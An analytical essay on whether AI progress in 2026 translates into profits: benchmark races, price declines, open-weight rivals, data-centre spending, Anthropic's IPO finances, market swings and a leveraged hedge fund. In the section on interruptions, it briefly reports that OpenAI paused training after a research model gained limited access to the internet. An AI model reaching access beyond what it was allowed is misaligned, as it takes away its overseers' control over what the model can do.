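In the autumn of 2026, three companies led at least one of two AI indexes within ten weeks. Anthropic set a record on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat it within the month, and Anthropic retook the lead on 9 November. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the other index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on 28 October, although only selected users could try it.

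A short lead can make an otherwise profitable model unprofitable. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop. After running costs, it earns $400 million a month while it is the best available and $100 million a month afterwards. If it leads for ten months of its first year, it earns $4.2 billion that year. If it leads for only two, it earns $1.8 billion, which doesn't cover its development cost. The industry's rate of progress could be the same in both cases.

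Customers do not switch as quickly as the rankings change, though. Anthropic's run rate grew 14% in October, even though GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index all month. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, so losing any one of them matters less. But most of the revenue depends on usage, which a customer can cut without cancelling its contract.

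Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the leaders can charge. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the main Chinese developers of such models, were about 2 to 12 months behind the frontier trend on Epoch AI's index from the end of 2024 to early 2026. In December 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If success rises with ability on that test as it does on METR's tasks, Ergo is behind by about 1.8 doublings, or eight months of progress.

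It may seem odd that anyone pays ten times as much for a model that is eight months ahead. The reason is the cost of failures. Let the stronger model cost 1 unit per attempt and the cheaper one 0.1, and let each failure cost the customer F units in checking and repair. The average cost per task is then

stronger model: 1 + 0.15F

cheaper model: 0.1 + 0.35F

The stronger model is the better buy when F is above 4.5. If an attempt with it costs $8, about what Claude Opus 5 cost on Cursor's coding test, the threshold is 4.5 times that, or $36. A single bad result can easily take up $36 worth of an engineer's time. A small lead in reliability is therefore worth a large difference in price for such work, but the cheap model is the better buy when a program catches failures at almost no cost.

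Falling prices also make it harder for a laboratory to increase revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a customer $1 million this year could cost $100,000 to $200,000 next year. The laboratory can keep that customer's spending up only by selling it more of the same work or harder work. Anthropic has managed this so far. Its revenue grew twelvefold, and if its customers had kept buying the same level of ability while prices fell this fast, they would have had to buy 60 to 120 times as much of it. Many of them must have moved on to better models or new uses.

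In *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*, a New Yorker article in Chinese translation, Cassidy (2026) is sceptical of investors' optimism about AI. He argues that it rests on the assumption that a few American companies will dominate the field and that customers will gladly pay high prices for their private models. More competition would undermine that optimism even if the technology did everything its makers hoped for.

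The profit could also go to the owners of computing power. Todd notes that the cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. An Nvidia H100 then rented for around $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Todd thinks that if AI could fully replace a remote office worker while chips remained scarce, the rent could move towards a typical US white-collar wage, about $50 an hour. Chip owners would earn far more, while laboratories that rent their computing power would see their largest expense rise.

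Investors who agree about the pace of progress can therefore disagree about which companies will benefit. Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. His fund has backed Anthropic, memory-chip makers and energy suppliers instead. He also thinks more than 400 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, could end up with little value because AI will destroy their competitive advantages. If that happens, someone who bought a broad index fund to profit from AI would mostly own companies that AI had harmed.

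The links between these companies make demand harder to judge. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of their investment comes back as cloud revenue. Ehsan notes that nobody can easily tell how much of that cloud demand would exist without the investment. The stakes also distort reported profits. Amazon's second-quarter earnings included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its holding in Anthropic, while Alphabet later took an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings.

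Anthropic's own headline losses are an equally poor guide. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that most of it is a paper loss on notes the company had issued to investors, which became more expensive as the company's value rose. By his account, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its operating result, which excludes the notes, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. So far, the company has roughly broken even while growing very fast.

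### Spending committed in advance

Companies have to order data centres years before they know how much customers will pay to use them. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) gives the four largest spenders' plans for 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
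| Meta | up to $145 billion |

The total of about $740 billion is 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of what these companies and Oracle have promised to spend, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more than the cash their businesses bring in.

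A delay matters more for this spending than for most investments because chips become outdated quickly. Suppose the $740 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% annual return. The equipment then has to earn about $195 billion a year after running costs. If paying customers arrive a year late and the equipment still becomes obsolete on schedule, it has to earn about $257 billion in each of the four remaining years, nearly a third more. The real effect would be smaller, since buildings and power connections last much longer than chips.

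Anthropic faces the same problem as a buyer of computing capacity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due by the end of 2030, which means an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

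If revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, it would fall $36 billion a year short of those payments, before salaries and other costs. One more doubling would cover the payments. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic could therefore survive a delay of a year or two, though a smaller company with similar contracts and less cash might not.

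### Interruptions that trend lines leave out

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Eleven days of progress is less than half a point on Epoch AI's index, too little to detect in the scores. Even Anthropic's planned six-week delay amounts to less than two points at the industry's usual pace.

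Limits on release could do more damage to revenue. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, progress would continue without reaching customers, and an investor who had predicted it correctly would earn nothing from it. If the leaders held back new models for about eight months and open-weight developers kept their current pace, free models would catch up with the products on sale.

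Companies would still get some value from models they kept to themselves. According to 晓静's account of Aschenbrenner's letter, Anthropic used about 15% of its computing power to run Claude internally in September 2026, and its agents worked 19 hours for every hour a human researcher worked. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on this use of AI, since the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate much of its research. But computing power that serves researchers can't also serve paying customers.

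Anthropic's shareholders would have little say in such a decision. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. An investor who considers AI dangerous might welcome this arrangement, but it allows the company to give up profit for safety.

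Governments can also interrupt the plan. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

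Opposition to data centres may matter more. In the November 2026 midterm elections, US voters backed limits on building them. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimated construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. With fewer data centres, laboratories could serve fewer customers, however good their models were.

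### What moved share prices

AI shares rose and fell sharply in the second half of 2026, and journalists mostly attributed the moves to costs, politics and interest rates.

| Date | Price moves | Explanation given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July | steep falls in memory-chip and AI cloud shares | heavy capital spending, higher borrowing costs |
| 5 November | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nasdaq −5.5%, Nvidia −9.3% | election results could slow data-centre construction |
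| 20 November | S&P 500 −3.7%, Nasdaq −5.3%, Anthropic −9.1% | high valuations, heavy spending, data-centre politics |
| 1 December | Nasdaq +1.3%, AMD +8.4%, Cerebras +17.3% | new contracts, recovery from November's falls |

The July explanation comes from Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*. The figures for 5 November come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and Radar Digital (2026), *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff*. Troise and Veiga (2026) describe the later fall in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, and Xinhua (2026) reports the December gains in *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*.

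Neither of November's big falls in AI shares followed bad news about the models. Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's index four days after the first fall, and METR published its update on rapidly improving capabilities on the day of the second. An investor who had known both results in advance and bought AI shares at the start of the month would have lost money by 20 November. Explanations of a single day's trading are partly guesswork, but good news about capability didn't prevent these losses.

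Interest rates matter because much of the expected profit is years away. If investors raise the return they require from 10% to 11% a year, a profit due next year loses 1% of its present value, and a profit due in ten years loses 9%. At the start of December, traders saw almost a 90% chance that the US central bank would raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point that month.

Anthropic's share price moved a lot in its first two weeks as a public company, while the evidence about AI capability changed little. The company sold shares at $83 on 19 November, and they closed at just over $97 that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell the next day, then dropped below $83, and were back above it by the end of the following week (ChinaTechNews.com, *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high*, 2026). By the morning of 2 December they had reached $112.71, more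 than a third above their low (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). Investors can't have learned enough about the pace of AI in those two weeks to justify that rise. On 4 December AI shares were falling again (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

### A fund that bet on fast progress

Aschenbrenner's fund is the best-known public test of whether an investor can profit from expecting fast AI progress. In a 2024 essay, he predicted that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks by 2027, that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, and that traditional software companies would struggle. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who judged that all of this had happened by November 2026. The fund bought shares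 in data-centre suppliers and bet against vulnerable software companies.

| Period | Fund's return |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 67% |
| July–September 2025 | 33% |
| October–December 2025 | 56% |
| January–June 2026 | 439% |
| July–September 2026 | −65% |

By the end of September 2026, an investor who joined the fund in April 2025 would have had about 6.5 times their money, while one with the same view of AI who joined the same fund at the end of June 2026 would have had about a third of theirs left.

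The difference came from borrowed money as well as timing. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund's leverage reached up to 400% and that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion in July. If a fund holds shares worth four times its own money, a 16% fall in those shares costs it 64% of its money, and a 25% fall leaves it with nothing. Before that point, its lenders issue margin calls, which are demands for more cash, and the fund has to sell shares at whatever price it can get.

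Situational Awareness sold Citadel, a larger investment firm, the part of its portfolio that it had financed with loans, at a discount. Zuckerman and colleagues note that the shares of companies in the portfolio rose once news of the sale came out. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing could have waited for the recovery. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, but that figure excludes the further falls of the autumn.

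One fund's results can't show whether its manager was skilful or lucky. The gains show that in early 2025 markets had not fully priced in the AI boom, or at least that other investors later became much more optimistic. The losses show that a correct forecast for the next few years doesn't prevent a bad month. Aschenbrenner has told investors that he will manage risk more carefully, but he has become bolder about AI. In his November letter, he predicts that 2027 alone will bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six.

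### What the price already includes

METR's chart and Epoch AI's index are public, so their trends should already influence share prices. An investor gains only if progress, or the profit from it, turns out better than other buyers expected. One way to find out what they expect is to work backwards from the price.

Ehsan calculated that Anthropic would be worth $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, which implies roughly $1.5 trillion at the 2 December price. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth $2.4 trillion by the end of that period. At a valuation of 20 times annual profit, it would then need to earn about $120 billion a year. The revenue required depends on its profit margin.

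| Profit margin in five years | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,210 billion | 72% |
| 25% | $480 billion | 43% |
| 40% | $300 billion | 30% |

An optimist can point out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing nearly fivefold a year. At that pace it would reach $480 billion in a little over 13 months, with almost four years to spare. A sceptic can reply that the company made an operating loss in its latest quarter, that the price of any given level of ability keeps falling, and that few companies have ever earned $120 billion in a year. They disagree mostly about margins and competition, so someone who is certain that time horizons will double every 4.3 months still can't tell which row of the table to choose.

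The calculation is also sensitive to the multiple of 20. If buyers in five years expect little further growth and pay only 12 times profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $200 billion a year to give the same return.

### What a delay costs

If a start-up's product needs AI that can handle tasks eight times as long as today's models can, the start-up must wait for the time horizon to double three times. That takes about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 21 months if it doubles every 7 months.

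Those dates assume that performance on benchmarks carries over to the customer's work. If real work instead trails benchmarks by a factor of 33, as in Naam's estimate, the start-up has to wait for about five more doublings. They add 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. (With a tenfold gap, the extra wait would be 12 to 23 months.)

Suppose the business will be worth $100 million on the day the product works, the team costs $2 million a month until then, and investors discount future money at 15% a year.

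| Case | Wait | Cash needed before launch | Present value of the business | Present value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast doubling, no lag | 11 months | $22 million | $88 million | $68 million |
| Slow doubling, no lag | 21 months | $42 million | $78 million | $41 million |
| Fast doubling, 33-fold lag | 29 months | $58 million | $71 million | $23 million |
| Slow doubling, 33-fold lag | 56 months | $112 million | $52 million | −$30 million |

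In every row, the models improve exponentially and the product eventually works, but the investment is excellent in the first row and loses money in the last. The lag reduces returns more than a slower doubling time does, since the investment is worth less with a fast trend and a lag than with a slow trend and no lag.

Discounting does less damage than the need for more cash. Between the best and worst cases, the present value of the business falls by about 40%, while the cash needed rises fivefold. A start-up that raised $50 million expecting a 21-month wait would run out of money after 25 months, and its investors would lose everything, even if its product was going to work in month 29.

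The company can reduce this risk by spending less until the models are nearly good enough. If it kept a small team at $0.3 million a month and hired the full team only for the last 11 months, it would need $35 million in cash for the longest wait instead of $112 million. The investment would then be worth about $30 million after costs, even in the slowest case. Benchmarks are useful despite their faults, because models improve on tests before they improve at real work, which gives the company advance notice. It can also run its own trials on customers' tasks every few months and expand when the results improve.

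Waiting for a better model is also risky, because it usually goes on sale to everyone at once and the start-up's rivals can launch in the same month. The $100 million valuation therefore depends on the company having something its rivals lack, such as customers' trust or access to data. A small team may find that harder to get than a large team would, and a competitor with more cash can use the wait to sign up the customers first.
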